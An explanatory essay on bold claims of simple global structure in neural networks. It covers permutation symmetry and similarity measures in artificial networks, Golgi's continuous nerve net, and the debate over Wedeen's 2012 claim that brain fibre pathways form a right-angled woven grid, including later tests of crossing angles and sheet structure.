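# Bold claims of simple global structure in neural networks and how they held up

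## What is a claim of simple global structure, and what could make it false?

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections. Brains contain biological neural networks, and engineers build artificial ones, which run as computer programs and underlie systems such as language models. Both kinds are usually too large to follow connection by connection, so researchers have looked for a simple overall plan instead. A *global structure claim* is a claim that one simple pattern describes a whole network, or all networks of a kind. For example, *The geometric structure of the brain fiber pathways* (2012) proposes that the brain's fibre pathways form a three-dimensional grid. Another such claim is that language models store concepts as directions in a space of numbers.

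Simple structure is appealing because, if it is real, a few measurements explain a whole system. Similarly, a visitor who knows that a city is a grid can find an address without walking every street. Discover magazine quoted the proponents of the brain grid making the same comparison: "not like London, but Manhattan".

### Biological and artificial networks

A biological neural network consists of nerve cells, or neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away and may branch many times. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. At most synapses, the axon stops 20 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) short of the next cell, and a chemical carries the signal across the gap.

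Artificial neural networks took their name and outline from biological neurons. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) traces the name to a simplified model of the neuron from 1943, and adds that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology. An artificial unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A very common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

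The units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer feeds the next. Units in the layers between the input and the output are called *hidden units*. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's *activation vector*. The activation vectors for a set of inputs together form the network's *representation* of those inputs.

*Training* sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, and a program then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so changing it gives an independent repeat. Two runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different weights, even if both networks do the task equally well. Several global structure claims concern whether such networks are still alike in some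 deeper way, a question that is hard to state precisely.

### Swapping two hidden units

A very small network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows the difficulty. Its output should be 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weights come from lecture slides by Kang. The network has two hidden ReLU units, A and B, which each give both inputs a weight of 1. A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of −1. The output is A's value minus twice B's value.

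Now let A and B change places, each keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights.

| Inputs | Activation vector, order A, B | Activation vector, order B, A | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row, and would for any other pair of inputs, but their lists of weights and biases differ in four of the eight entries. If we list each hidden unit's two input weights and bias, then the two output weights, the original network is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2 and the swapped one is 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −2, 1.

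Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. This property is called *permutation symmetry*. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with H hidden units has H! equivalent orderings (H × (H − 1) × … × 1), as Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing*. For ten units, that is 3,628,800.

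So unit 5 in one network need not correspond to unit 5 in another. Both XOR networks work perfectly, but averaging them weight by weight gives a useless network, with outputs of 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 in the four rows. Before averaging networks, researchers must match up their units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduces three algorithms that reorder one network's units to line up with another's so that the two can be merged.

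The other solution is to compare something that does not depend on the order of the units. One can measure how similar a network's activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting table with another network's table for the same inputs. In the example, multiplying the vectors for the last two rows entry by entry and adding up the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 before the swap and 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 after it. Many comparisons between networks, and between networks and brains, use tables like this.

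### Strong and weak forms

Most claims of global structure have a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the pattern holds without exception, so that all the fibres of the brain follow the grid, or all concepts in a language model are directions. In the weak form, it holds approximately, for some parts.

The strong and weak forms need different evidence. One clear exception refutes the strong form, and examples can establish it only if researchers chose them in a way that represents the whole network. A handful of solid examples is enough to establish the weak form. But the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, and it loses much of the original claim's appeal, because knowing that some parts of a network have a simple structure doesn't tell you what the rest looks like. Researchers go wrong when they collect evidence for the weak form and announce the strong one, or when they answer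 criticism of the strong form by retreating to the weak one.

The most useful claims say how much of the network follows the pattern and how closely, because a measurement can show them to be false. Ainsworth and colleagues qualified their claim in words. They argued that, after accounting for the order of the units, the weight settings that give low error "often" form "(nearly) a single basin", meaning one connected region. The same paper gives a counterexample to the unqualified version.

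### Patterns that come from the method

The most direct way for a strong claim to fail is for someone to find an exception. The evidence for the claim can also fail, if it turns out to be an *artefact*, a pattern that comes from the measurement or analysis method and would appear even if the thing measured lacked it. Finding an artefact removes a reason to believe in the structure and reopens the question, but it doesn't show that the structure is absent.

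Sometimes a method of measurement can find only the claimed pattern, whether or not it exists. Suppose a mapping program rounds the direction of every street to north, south, east or west. It will correctly draw Manhattan as a grid, but it will also draw Venice as one. More data from the same program wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every city would look like a grid. Finding the error would require a different method or a test on a city whose plan is already known.

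Selection can also mislead, even when the instrument is good. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads. A report that describes only this person contains no made-up data, but it gives the reader a false belief about coins. A large artificial network has thousands of units and far more combinations of them, so a researcher who searches for the clearest example of a pattern will generally find something impressive.

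The experimenter may also have built the pattern in. A clustering program set to divide data into five groups will return five groups, even if the data have no natural groups. With artificial networks, people also design the network and choose its training data, so a structure that seems to have emerged by itself may result from one of those choices.

A high score does not by itself show that the claimed structure exists. Suppose two friends each pick their ten favourite films from a list of twenty and have seven in common. This is weaker evidence of similar taste than it looks, because they would share five on average if both had picked at random. Some films are also popular with nearly everyone, so two strangers might well share six or seven. To measure this, one could collect lists from many people, pair them at random, and average the overlap. That average is a *null baseline*, the score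 a method gives when the claimed structure is absent. Seven shared films would be strong evidence of similar taste if the baseline were zero, weak evidence if it were five, and no evidence if it were seven. For neural networks, researchers usually get the baseline by shuffling the data or by running the same analysis on an untrained network. A careless choice of baseline can make the result look stronger than it is.

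The tables of pairwise similarities described above have this problem. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden units on the XOR task from random starting weights and got six distinct solutions. These fall into two families that both solve the task but compute different functions, and the similarity tables of one family are nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. This match between tables and functions can fail when networks have extra hidden units. Theiss and colleagues showed networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables.

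A hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero contributes nothing to the output, but its value still appears in the activation vector. If its incoming weights are large enough, it dominates the table. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of possible scores widens as the layer grows, up to limits that do not depend on the function. When there are few test inputs compared with the numbers that make up each input, as often happens with images, a network can compute the same function and still score close to 1 or close to −1 against any table.

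This result concerns which networks could exist, and training may well avoid the contrived ones. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, preferring the smallest weights leaves only one possible table for each function. But a similarity score alone does not show whether two networks compute the same thing.

### Golgi's continuous net

Neuroscience had a dispute of this kind long before artificial networks existed. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi hardened pieces of brain in potassium dichromate, soaked them in silver nitrate, and found that whole nerve cells turned black. *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine* (Bock, 2013) explains that the stain picks out only 1 to 5 per cent of the cells, for reasons still unknown. This is a great advantage because the branches of a single cell stand out against a clear background.

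The leading theory of the time held that the dendrites of all nerve cells fuse into one continuous net. Golgi rejected this and proposed a net of axon branches instead. In his Nobel lecture, *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) described a "diffuse nerve network" present in all layers of the brain's grey matter, to which every nerve element of the central nervous system contributes. This is a global structure claim in its strong form. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who shared the prize, argued instead that the nervous system consists of separate cells that meet without merging.

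Golgi's stain did not reveal synapses. The gap at a synapse is far narrower than the roughly 200 nanometres that a light microscope can resolve, so an axon that stops at another cell and an axon that runs into it may look the same. The slices were also thick, and *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) calls the net an illusion created by the overlapping and interlocking axons of different cells.

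The stain cannot fully explain Golgi's conclusion, though, since Cajal used the same stain and concluded the opposite. But Cajal had improved the procedure and worked on young animals, whose axons have less of the sheath that keeps the silver out. Golgi also seems to have added some of the net himself. Mazzarello (2011), in *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, found that Golgi's drawings from 1873 to 1885 show the axon branches in the cerebellum as independent of one another, while those for the Nobel lecture show them merging into a network that fills an entire layer.

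Other methods had already given reasons to doubt the net. In 1887 the Swiss psychiatrist August Forel reported that when he cut a bundle of nerve fibres, only the cells those fibres belonged to degenerated. Golgi replied in the lecture that such degeneration proved nothing against a net. He also said that the fibres did not need to fuse, since close contact was enough to pass an impulse on, which left little difference between his net and what Cajal believed. Yet he went on speaking of the "anatomical and functional continuity" of nerve cells.

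In the 1950s, electron microscope images settled the matter by showing gaps between neurons. A much weaker claim is still true: at a minority of synapses, tiny channels let electric current flow directly from one neuron to the next.

When Marco Catani and colleagues disputed the brain grid in 2012, they cited Golgi's net as a precedent against it. Another of Golgi's discoveries is a precedent for the other side. In 1898 he described a second, smaller net inside the nerve cell, which many biologists dismissed for decades as an artefact of the chemicals. Electron microscopy proved it real in the same decade that it disproved the first net. The second net is now called the Golgi apparatus and is found in both animal and plant cells.

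## Why was the brain said to be wired as a grid, and why did critics call it an artefact?

The brain grid reported in 2012 came from scans that do not show individual fibres, whereas Golgi could see whole cells. A computer reconstructed every pathway in the grid. To judge whether the grid is real or an artefact, one has to know how the method infers the paths of fibres from the movement of water.

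### From moving water to a fibre map

Water molecules in the brain constantly move at random. In white matter, which consists mostly of long axons, they move more easily along the axons than across them, because membranes and fatty sheaths hinder movement across them. *Diffusion MRI*, a type of brain scan, uses this difference to infer which way the axons run.

The scanner applies a brief magnetic pulse whose strength changes steadily along one chosen direction, waits a few hundredths of a second, and then applies another pulse to undo the effect. The second pulse exactly cancels the effect of the first for molecules that have stayed put, but not for those that have moved along the chosen direction, so movement reduces the signal from that spot. A large drop means water moves freely in that direction. Repeating the measurement with other directions and pulse strengths shows how readily water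 moves in each direction within each small box of tissue, or *voxel*.

A voxel is much wider than an axon. *The Lamellar Structure of the Brain Fiber Pathways* (Galinsky and Frank, 2016), a later study that rejects the grid, puts axon diameters at about 0.1 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). It estimates that between 100,000 and a billion fibres would fill the cross-section of one voxel. The profile is therefore an average over many fibres. If all the fibres in a voxel run the same way, the profile has one peak, pointing along them. If two bundles cross there, it should have two peaks. But each peak is broad, and when the bundles cross at a small angle, the peaks blur into one that points somewhere between the two bundles.

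Diffusion tensor imaging, the older and simpler form of the technique, fits a single ellipsoid to each voxel, so it finds only one direction even if the voxel contains several fibre bundles. *Diffusion spectrum imaging* (DSI), which Van Wedeen of Massachusetts General Hospital developed, takes many more measurements to recover the full diffusion profile. The software then uses the profile's peaks as its estimate of the fibre directions.

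*Tractography* joins the peaks into pathways. In the simplest version, the program starts at a chosen point and takes a small step along the peak there. At each new position, it follows the peak closest to its current heading. It stops when the next turn would be too sharp or the profile is too round to give a direction. The resulting curve is an inferred route rather than an observed axon, and its direction at every crossing depends on a rule in the software.

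### The woven grid

Wedeen, Rosene and colleagues first presented the grid at a conference, in *The fiber pathways of the brain organized as a highly curved woven grid* (2011). They scanned preserved whole brains for 14 to 21 hours each, far longer than a living person can lie still, with voxels only 0.35 to 0.45 millimetres across. Each scan used 515 combinations of pulse direction and strength, arranged like the points of a cubic lattice. The full article, *The geometric structure of the brain fiber pathways*, appeared in *Science* in March 2012. It covers preserved brains of rhesus monkeys, owl monkeys, marmosets and galagos (small nocturnal primates), along with human brains, some of them in living subjects. It describes 515 "directions", though many of the lattice points share a direction and differ only in strength.

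The group wanted to explain how an embryo can build something as tangled as the forebrain. Anatomists already knew that fibres in the brainstem and spinal cord run in parallel families along the three axes of the body: head to tail, middle to side, and back to belly. Nobody had established a similar plan for the forebrain of advanced species. The best evidence on its connections came from injecting live animals' brains with tracers, compounds that spread along axons. By the group's own account, tracer studies had found only limited signs of geometric order. But tracers mark a small fraction of the pathways in any one brain, so they are poorly suited to showing how pathways are arranged relative to one another.

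Diffusion MRI maps all of the white matter at once, and Wedeen's group added a new way to view these maps. For any path, their software displayed every other path that shares at least one voxel with it, a set they called the *path neighbourhood*. They began with a long bundle in the rhesus brain that ends in the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head. Its neighbourhood was a single curved sheet of parallel paths, all crossing the bundle at nearly right angles.

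In the frontal lobe, they started from a small region instead of a named bundle, found the paths through it, and then found the paths that touched those. The paths formed two interwoven families, one running from side to side through the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and the other running from front to back, "like the warp and weft of a fabric". In the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, paths from four starting regions formed the edges and faces of a curved box, with sheets of paths at several depths and other paths perpendicular to the sheets.

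The article generalized from such cases to the whole brain. The group saw no diagonal paths in the box. Elsewhere, they examined a place where tracers had shown a pathway changing course, and reported that the pathway splits and turns from one axis to another. They reported sheets throughout the cerebral white matter of every species, and no pathway without them. On this account, the large bundles that anatomists have named are only the dense parts of a continuous fabric. This is a strong claim about global structure, and its only real qualification is the word "nearly" before "right angles".

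The group proposed that chemical gradients create the grid. Early in development, the concentrations of certain signalling substances vary across the embryo, and growing axons can follow these gradients. Three of them would set the grid's layout, and later growth would bend the grid but preserve its structure. An axon would then need very little guidance. The article compares the grid to the lane markers of a highway, where the only real decision is when to exit. Evolution could also shift a whole family of parallel paths slightly without rewiring the brain. To test the explanation, the group proposed scanning embryonic brains to check whether the pathways grow out of the three original directions.

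The article links the sheets to gradients by citing the Frobenius theorem, a result in geometry. As the article states the theorem, three families of curves in space cross one another in sheets if and only if they are the gradients of three quantities that vary from place to place. This means the quantities exist mathematically, but it doesn't show that any of them was ever the concentration of a chemical, and the article rightly offers its developmental explanation as a hypothesis.

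The press was less reserved. Yong (2012), in *The brain is full of Manhattan-like grids*, quoted Wedeen as having expected "a pure mess". In LiveScience's *Spectacular Brain Images Reveal Surprisingly Simple Structure*, Wedeen said that the fibres crossing any given fibre "invariably" come in parallel, like the teeth of a comb, and added that this was "a really strong invariably". The same article quoted Marsel Mesulam, who directed a centre for cognitive neurology at Northwestern University and was not involved in the study. He found the work very exciting but wanted researchers to confirm it with traditional anatomical methods.

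### Why shallow crossings disappear

In September 2012 *Science* published a comment by Marco Catani, Istvan Bodi and Flavio Dell'Acqua. They mainly objected that the method could hardly have found anything except right angles. They wrote that some methods of this type cannot separate bundles that cross at less than about 75 degrees. They used a different analysis, *spherical deconvolution*, which resolves crossings down to about 45 degrees. It takes the signal expected from one bundle of parallel fibres and computes which mixture of such bundles would produce the profile in the voxel.

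To see how much this matters, suppose that a brain's true crossing angles are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, with no preference for right angles, and that each method detects every crossing above its limit and none below.

| Smallest angle the method separates | Share of all crossings it reports | Share of reported crossings between 75 and 90 degrees | Average reported angle |
|---|---|---|---|
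| 75 degrees | 17% | 100% | 82.5 degrees |
| 45 degrees | 50% | 33% | 67.5 degrees |
| 0 degrees | 100% | 17% | 45 degrees |

With the 75-degree limit, every crossing in the results looks nearly perpendicular, although five out of six crossings in this brain are not. The hidden crossings leave no visible gap. Where two bundles meet at 40 degrees, the software finds one peak about 20 degrees from each. It may draw a path along that peak, in a direction that neither bundle takes, or the path may stop. Galinsky and Frank summarise the comment as suggesting that paths through shallow crossings tend to end in the deep white matter, which leaves mostly perpendicular crossings in the final picture.

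This also weakens the argument based on finding the grid in several species. A biased method would produce the same grid in galagos, monkeys and humans, as the street-mapping program in the previous section does with different cities.

Galinsky and Frank estimated the angular resolution of DSI by counting measurement points. Its cubic lattice has many points at the strongest pulse settings but only six at the weakest. Those six lie along three perpendicular axes, so each represents a sixth of all possible directions. Averaged over all strengths, the lattice's estimated angular resolution was less than half as fine as that of a scheme with 552 measurements arranged in spherical shells. This estimate makes the bias plausible, but it doesn't establish the smallest angle that Wedeen's scans could separate. That would require a test on bundles whose crossing angle is known.

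Catani and colleagues also counted fibre crossings in ten healthy human brains and found that less than 12 per cent were at right angles. Neuroskeptic, in the blog post *Brain Wiring*, described the distribution of angles as having no clear peak at 90 degrees.

The 12 per cent share of right-angle crossings is about what chance predicts, or lower, if "right-angle" means 80 to 90 degrees, the band that Galinsky and Frank used when they compared their own data with this figure. If crossing angles were spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, 11 per cent would fall in that band. If the fibres pointed in random directions in three-dimensional space, 17 per cent would, because there are far more ways for a line to be nearly perpendicular to another than nearly parallel to it. A method that misses shallow crossings will also overstate the share of steep ones, so the true figure may be lower than 12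 per cent. The count does not show the large excess of right angles expected in a brain built as a rectangular grid.

Another complaint was that the original evidence was mainly qualitative and came from chosen regions. Wedeen's group relied on pictures of path neighbourhoods, and Galinsky and Frank likewise describe the evidence as a visual assessment without numbers. The software was interactive, so a researcher could try one starting point after another and keep the clearest results. Nothing suggests that Wedeen's group did this in bad faith, and they looked at many regions in several species. But to support a claim about all the white matter, they would have needed to sample the starting points at random, or use all of them, and report what share fitted the pattern.

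Catani and colleagues also appealed to dissection, which shows fibres that fan out, merge, or touch and part again ("kissing" fibres). Diffusion methods of the time tended to show all of these as crossings. They emphasised the fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, which spread out to every region of the cortex and join other fibres at ever shallower angles on the way. They wrote that the grid model does not account for these fibres.

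That is a little unfair, since Wedeen and colleagues had treated the pathways between cortex and thalamus as the third axis of the grid. Fibres that fan out can still fit a curved grid, just as the spokes of a wheel spread out but meet the rim at right angles. Fibres that gradually merge into a bundle are much harder to fit.

The comment's last warning was about circular reasoning. *The geometric structure of the brain fiber pathways* had suggested using the grid to check tractography, so that a reconstruction would be considered more credible if it was consistent with the grid. Catani and colleagues saw "a serious risk" in this, because the evidence for the grid itself came from tractography. If researchers reject reconstructions that show no grid, they can never find an error in the original.

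### Can a bias towards right angles make surfaces?

Wedeen, Rosene and colleagues (2012) replied in the same issue with *Response to comment on "The geometric structure of the brain fiber pathways"*. They conceded nothing and maintained that the geometric thesis was the best account of the available evidence.

The grid's proponents first defended their data, saying that their scans had three times the diffusion resolution of the critics' comparison scans. They also argued that sampling on a lattice carries less risk of bias than the alternatives when researchers do not know the fine structure of the tissue. This argument has some merit, because spherical deconvolution has to assume what signal a single bundle gives, and a wrong assumption will distort the directions it finds. Better resolution should also let DSI separate bundles that cross at shallower angles. But the critics' objection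 was about angles, and it is hard to work out how many degrees of improvement these advantages provide.

Next, they argued that conventional tractography was itself producing an artefact. Most tractography programs do not follow sharp turns, with a typical limit of one radian (about 57 degrees) per voxel, so they would lose any real pathway that turns a sharp corner. The reply argued that the fibres of the corticospinal tract, which runs from the cortex down to the spinal cord, keep to two local grid orientations and pass from one to the other by sharp turns. According to the reply, these fibres turn where conventional tractography shows them ending. As Neuroskeptic noted, the reply also cited earlier anatomists who had seen such abrupt corners, and it reproduced an old drawing of a monkey brain that shows them.

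This is a fair point about the critics' software, and it means that a smooth path on a screen does not prove a smooth path in the brain. But diffusion MRI cannot distinguish a diagonal route from a staircase of right-angled steps smaller than a voxel. If a defender of the grid may reinterpret every diagonal as a hidden staircase, diffusion MRI can neither refute nor support the claim that there are no diagonals. The old drawing shows that some fibres turn corners, but Catani and colleagues' argument did not depend on denying that.

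The reply's strongest argument was that even if the method did favour right angles, this would not explain why the crossing paths lie together in common surfaces, or sheets. The original article had already made this case, pointing out that two families of curves in three-dimensional space hardly ever share any surfaces, just as several points hardly ever happen to fall on one straight line.

This is correct, as an example shows. In a block of tissue, one family of fibres could run due east everywhere, while the other runs north on a slope that steepens towards the east. The slope is zero at the western edge, and one millimetre east of there the fibres rise one millimetre for each millimetre north. The two families cross at exactly 90 degrees everywhere, because a line that goes only north and up is perpendicular to one that goes east.

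A path that starts at the western edge and follows the fibres one millimetre east, north, west and then south ends a millimetre above its starting point, because the northward leg climbs a millimetre and the southward leg is level. No choice of lengths for the four legs will close the loop. If the fibres lay in sheets, the path would stay in one sheet, and some choice of lengths would bring it back to its start. Fibres can therefore cross at right angles throughout a block of tissue without forming any sheets, so a method that merely favours right angles need not produce sheets.

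Wedeen and colleagues had offered this as their validation, reporting that four-sided circuits of paths in the scans formed closed loops rather than open spirals. They added that each processing step is local, involving one voxel or its immediate neighbours, while the sheets extend over long distances. A local rule can impose a long-range pattern if it refers to the same fixed axes everywhere, as the street-mapping program does with north and east. But the sheets in the brain scans curve with the tissue, so rounding to fixed axes would not easily account for them.

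Still, the argument supports less than it seems to, because the comb-like picture that so impressed Wedeen is not evidence of woven sheets. If the fibres that cross a single fibre run roughly parallel to their neighbours, they always form a surface, whatever the rest of the brain is like. In the example above, the northward fibres that cross any one eastward fibre form a surface twisted like a propeller blade. In a woven sheet, the other eastward fibres lie in the surface too, and only closed loops can show this.

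Small loops also come close to closing even without sheets. In the example, a loop with one-millimetre sides misses by a millimetre, but a loop with half-millimetre sides misses by only a quarter of a millimetre. That gap is smaller than one voxel in the group's sharpest scans, so someone judging by eye would probably call the loop closed. The claim that closure is wildly improbable holds for exact closure, which no scan can show.

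The group had some evidence from outside diffusion MRI. They cut a thin slice of rhesus brain parallel to the sheets in the occipital lobe, and under the microscope its axons crossed in two directions. The two families at this spot are therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but a single slice from one chosen place is weak evidence about other places. They also checked that their method recovers the three known axes of the brainstem, but that doesn't show whether it would find a grid where there isn't one, which was the point in dispute.

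The reply answers the criticism that a bias toward right angles explains everything in the pictures. It does not explain why right-angle crossings were no more common than chance in the ten brains the critics studied, unless conventional tractography gets most of the angles wrong. The pictures still cover only chosen regions, and the reply does not account for the merging fibres that anatomists see in dissection.

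The argument about surfaces works just as well if the fibres cross at 30 degrees as at 90, and it does not cover fibres that the method failed to detect. It is therefore an argument only for *sheet structure* among the detected fibres, meaning that two families of crossing fibres lie in common surfaces. This is an interesting claim, but a good deal weaker than the claim that every pathway in the brain belongs to a rectangular grid with no diagonals. Testing even the weaker claim would require measuring, throughout the white matter, how far the loops are from closing.

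## What did finer measurements of brain fibres show?

The brain grid hypothesis claims both that fibres cross at right angles and that they form sheets. As the example of the sloping fibres showed, fibres can cross at right angles without forming sheets. After the exchange in *Science*, different groups tested the two claims by different methods. Their results counted against the right angles but were somewhat more favourable to the sheets.

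### Counting the right angles

Galinsky and Frank measured crossing angles with their own tractography method. It estimates fibre directions and paths together, using information from neighbouring voxels, rather than finding peaks separately in each voxel and then joining them. It does not assume a particular number of fibre directions in a voxel or limit how sharply a path may turn. Wedeen's group had blamed such limits on turning for hiding the corners of the grid.

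The main data came from one subject of the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans, with voxels 1.5 millimetres wide. The program traced paths from up to 5 million starting points, drawn at random from a distribution calculated from the scan, and kept the 2.5 million or so that were at least 60 millimetres long. It then compared every pair of paths within each voxel, about 1.7 trillion pairs in 321,631 voxels. The angles were spread fairly evenly from about 10 to 90 degrees, and about 12 per cent of the pairs crossed at 80 to 90 degrees. Galinsky and Frank then scanned six more people and confined the tracking to the deep white matter, where the grid was supposed to be clearest. The distribution of angles was similar, with no peak at large angles.

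If fibres pointed in random directions, about 17 per cent of crossings would be within 10 degrees of perpendicular, which is more than Galinsky and Frank found. This percentage can be worked out by picturing one fibre along the axis of a globe. A second fibre within 10 degrees of perpendicular to it points somewhere in the belt between 10 degrees south and 10 degrees north. The area of such a belt is proportional to its height along the axis, so it covers a share of the globe equal to sin 10°, or about 0.17. The polar caps, where the two fibres are within 10 degrees of parallel, cover only 1.5 per cent.

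Galinsky and Frank's model of random fibres treats every angle as equally likely, which is correct only for fibres that all lie in one plane. They tried to correct for the third dimension, but apparently in the wrong way. The usual correction divides the count at each angle by the sine of that angle. They multiplied by the cosine instead and got a most likely crossing angle of around 18 degrees. Multiplying by the cosine brings any curve down to zero at 90 degrees, so the 18-degree figure is weak evidence about how the fibres cross.

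The 12 per cent figure also underestimates how often bundles cross at nearly right angles, because it includes pairs of paths from the same bundle. Suppose a voxel contains two bundles of 100 paths each, crossing at exactly 90 degrees. There are 10,000 pairs with one path from each bundle and 9,900 pairs within a bundle, so nearly half of the pairs have an angle near zero even though the bundles are perpendicular. If 30 per cent of the measured pairs were of paths from the same bundle, near-perpendicular crossings would make up 17 per cent of the rest, which is the share expected by chance. If half were, the figure would be 24 per cent. Galinsky and Frank did not separate the two kinds of pair, so their 12 per cent figure is not evidence that bundles cross at right angles less often than expected by chance.

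The shape of the curve is better evidence. Two crossing bundles should produce one bump near zero and another around their crossing angle, even if both bundles fan out somewhat. If the brain were built as a rectangular grid, the second bump would be near 90 degrees in voxel after voxel and would stand out when the voxels were added together. No such bump appeared in the combined data for any of the seven brains. Within single voxels, some bundles crossed at 20 degrees and others at 45 or 90, and some voxels contained three or more directions.

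The trillions of pairs add less certainty than one might think, because 10,000 paths in a voxel yield about 50 million pairs without any new measurement of the tissue. Galinsky and Frank treated the pairs as independent when they calculated that two peaks about 8 degrees apart stood out from the noise by some 600 standard deviations. Their calculation shows that the peaks are in the program's output, but not that the fibres in that voxel cross at 8 degrees. Still, Catani's group and Galinsky and Frank used quite different methods, and neither found an excess of right angles, so there is now very little evidence that brain fibres generally cross at right angles.

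### A lamellar brain?

Galinsky and Frank rejected one simple pattern and proposed another. They described the paths as branching at small angles, like trees, and argued that a *lamellar vector field* approximates the fibres of the whole brain well.

The directions of the fibres form a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point. The field's *curl* at a point is the axis around which the neighbouring arrows rotate. The strands of a rope wind around its length, so their curl points roughly along the strands. Fibres that bend side by side, like the lanes of a road going round a corner, have a curl perpendicular to them. A field is lamellar if its curl is perpendicular to the fibres everywhere. All the fibres then cross a stack of surfaces at right angles.

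No measured field would meet this condition exactly. Galinsky and Frank therefore counted a stretch of fibre as approximately lamellar if its curl was more than 45 degrees from the fibre's direction, and as approximately helical otherwise. They coloured the two kinds in pictures of the brain and called the prevalence of lamellar fibres "strikingly obvious".

The globe gives a null baseline here as well. If the curl pointed in a random direction, it would be more than 45 degrees away from the fibre 71 per cent of the time. The pictures would therefore look mostly lamellar even if there were no pattern. The test is how far the real share exceeds 71 per cent, which is hard to judge from pictures. A real excess would not be evidence against Wedeen's grid either. In an exactly rectangular grid made of sheets, each family of fibres is perpendicular to the sheets formed by the other two, so each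 family is lamellar.

### Measuring how far the loops miss

The angles between fibres inside single voxels cannot show whether the fibres form sheets. Two directions at one point define a plane, whatever the angle between them. Fibres form sheets only if the planes at neighbouring points join into a surface, which depends on how the directions change from place to place. Galinsky and Frank's conclusion that there is no evidence for crossing sheets therefore goes beyond what they measured. They are right, though, that sheets presuppose distinct families of fibres. Where the directions form a continuous spread, it is unclear which fibres would be woven together.

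The standard tool for this question is the *Lie bracket*, which measures the gap left by a four-legged loop like the one in the example. Let V and W be the direction fields of two families of fibres, and let the loop run a distance *a* along V and *b* along W, then back by the same distances. For small steps, the gap is approximately *a* × *b* × [V, W], where the arrow [V, W] is the Lie bracket. It can also be calculated without walking, from the formula

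[V, W] = J<sub>W</sub>V − J<sub>V</sub>W.

Here J<sub>W</sub>V is the rate at which the direction of the second family changes as one moves along the first, and J<sub>V</sub>W is the rate at which the direction of the first changes as one moves along the second.

According to the Frobenius theorem, the two families form surfaces exactly when the bracket lies in the plane of V and W at every point. They can therefore form surfaces even if there is a gap, as long as it lies within that plane. For example, someone in France who walks 100 kilometres north, then east, south and west will not get back to the exact starting point, because the circles of latitude shrink towards the pole, but will stay on the Earth's surface throughout. Only the part of the gap that points out of the plane, called the *normal component*, prevents the families from forming surfaces. In the example of the sloping fibres,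 the whole gap points out of the plane, and the walker ends up directly above the starting point.

Chantal Tax, then at University Medical Center Utrecht, led the main effort to measure sheet structure in brain scans. In the 2014 conference paper *Towards Quantification of the Brain's Sheet Structure*, Tax, Dela Haije and colleagues tested whether the loop method, which Wedeen's group had used, could tell sheets from non-sheets. They simulated two families of fibres that lie in a bowl-shaped surface and another two that form no surface. The second pair was the kind of control that the grid claim needed, because it was known to contain no sheets. They then added noise and traced loops with sides of up to 5 millimetres. The method distinguished the two cases except when the noise was strong or the voxels were large. The loops could be neither too short nor too long, because a longer loop leaves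 a larger gap, which is easier to measure, but errors accumulate and the simple formula for the gap becomes less accurate.

In a real scan the gap is never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how small a gap to count as zero. In *Mapping the brain's "Sheet Probability Index" (SPI) with diffusion MRI*, Tax, Dela Haije and colleagues made 20 artificial repeats of a scan by fitting a model to the signal and resampling the leftover errors. They calculated the normal component in each repeat and fitted a bell curve to the results. The *sheet probability index* is the share of that curve within a fixed tolerance of zero, which they set at 0.008. In their simulations, where the voxels were 1 millimetre wide, this tolerance amounts to a gap of 0.2 millimetres on a loop with sides of 5 millimetres.

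Despite its name, the index is not the probability that a sheet exists. If the true value is zero and repeated measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.008, the index is 0.68. If they scatter twice as widely, it drops to 0.38, although the sheet is just as real. A low score can therefore mean that there is no sheet or that the scan is too noisy. A wider tolerance would raise every score.

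The full study, *Sheet Probability Index (SPI)* (Tax, Haije and colleagues, 2016), came out the same year. It found some regions where the data support sheets, some where they do not, and some where no reliable conclusion is possible. Several high-scoring areas recurred across subjects, scanners, resolutions and signal models. If the peaks in diffusion MRI reflect real axons, which the group called a "strong assumption", then fibres form sheets at well-defined locations rather than wherever they cross.

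This contradicts the 2012 article, which reported no pathway without sheets. It also makes it less likely that the sheets are an artefact of one group's scanner or software. But agreement between scanners does not rule out an error common to all diffusion MRI.

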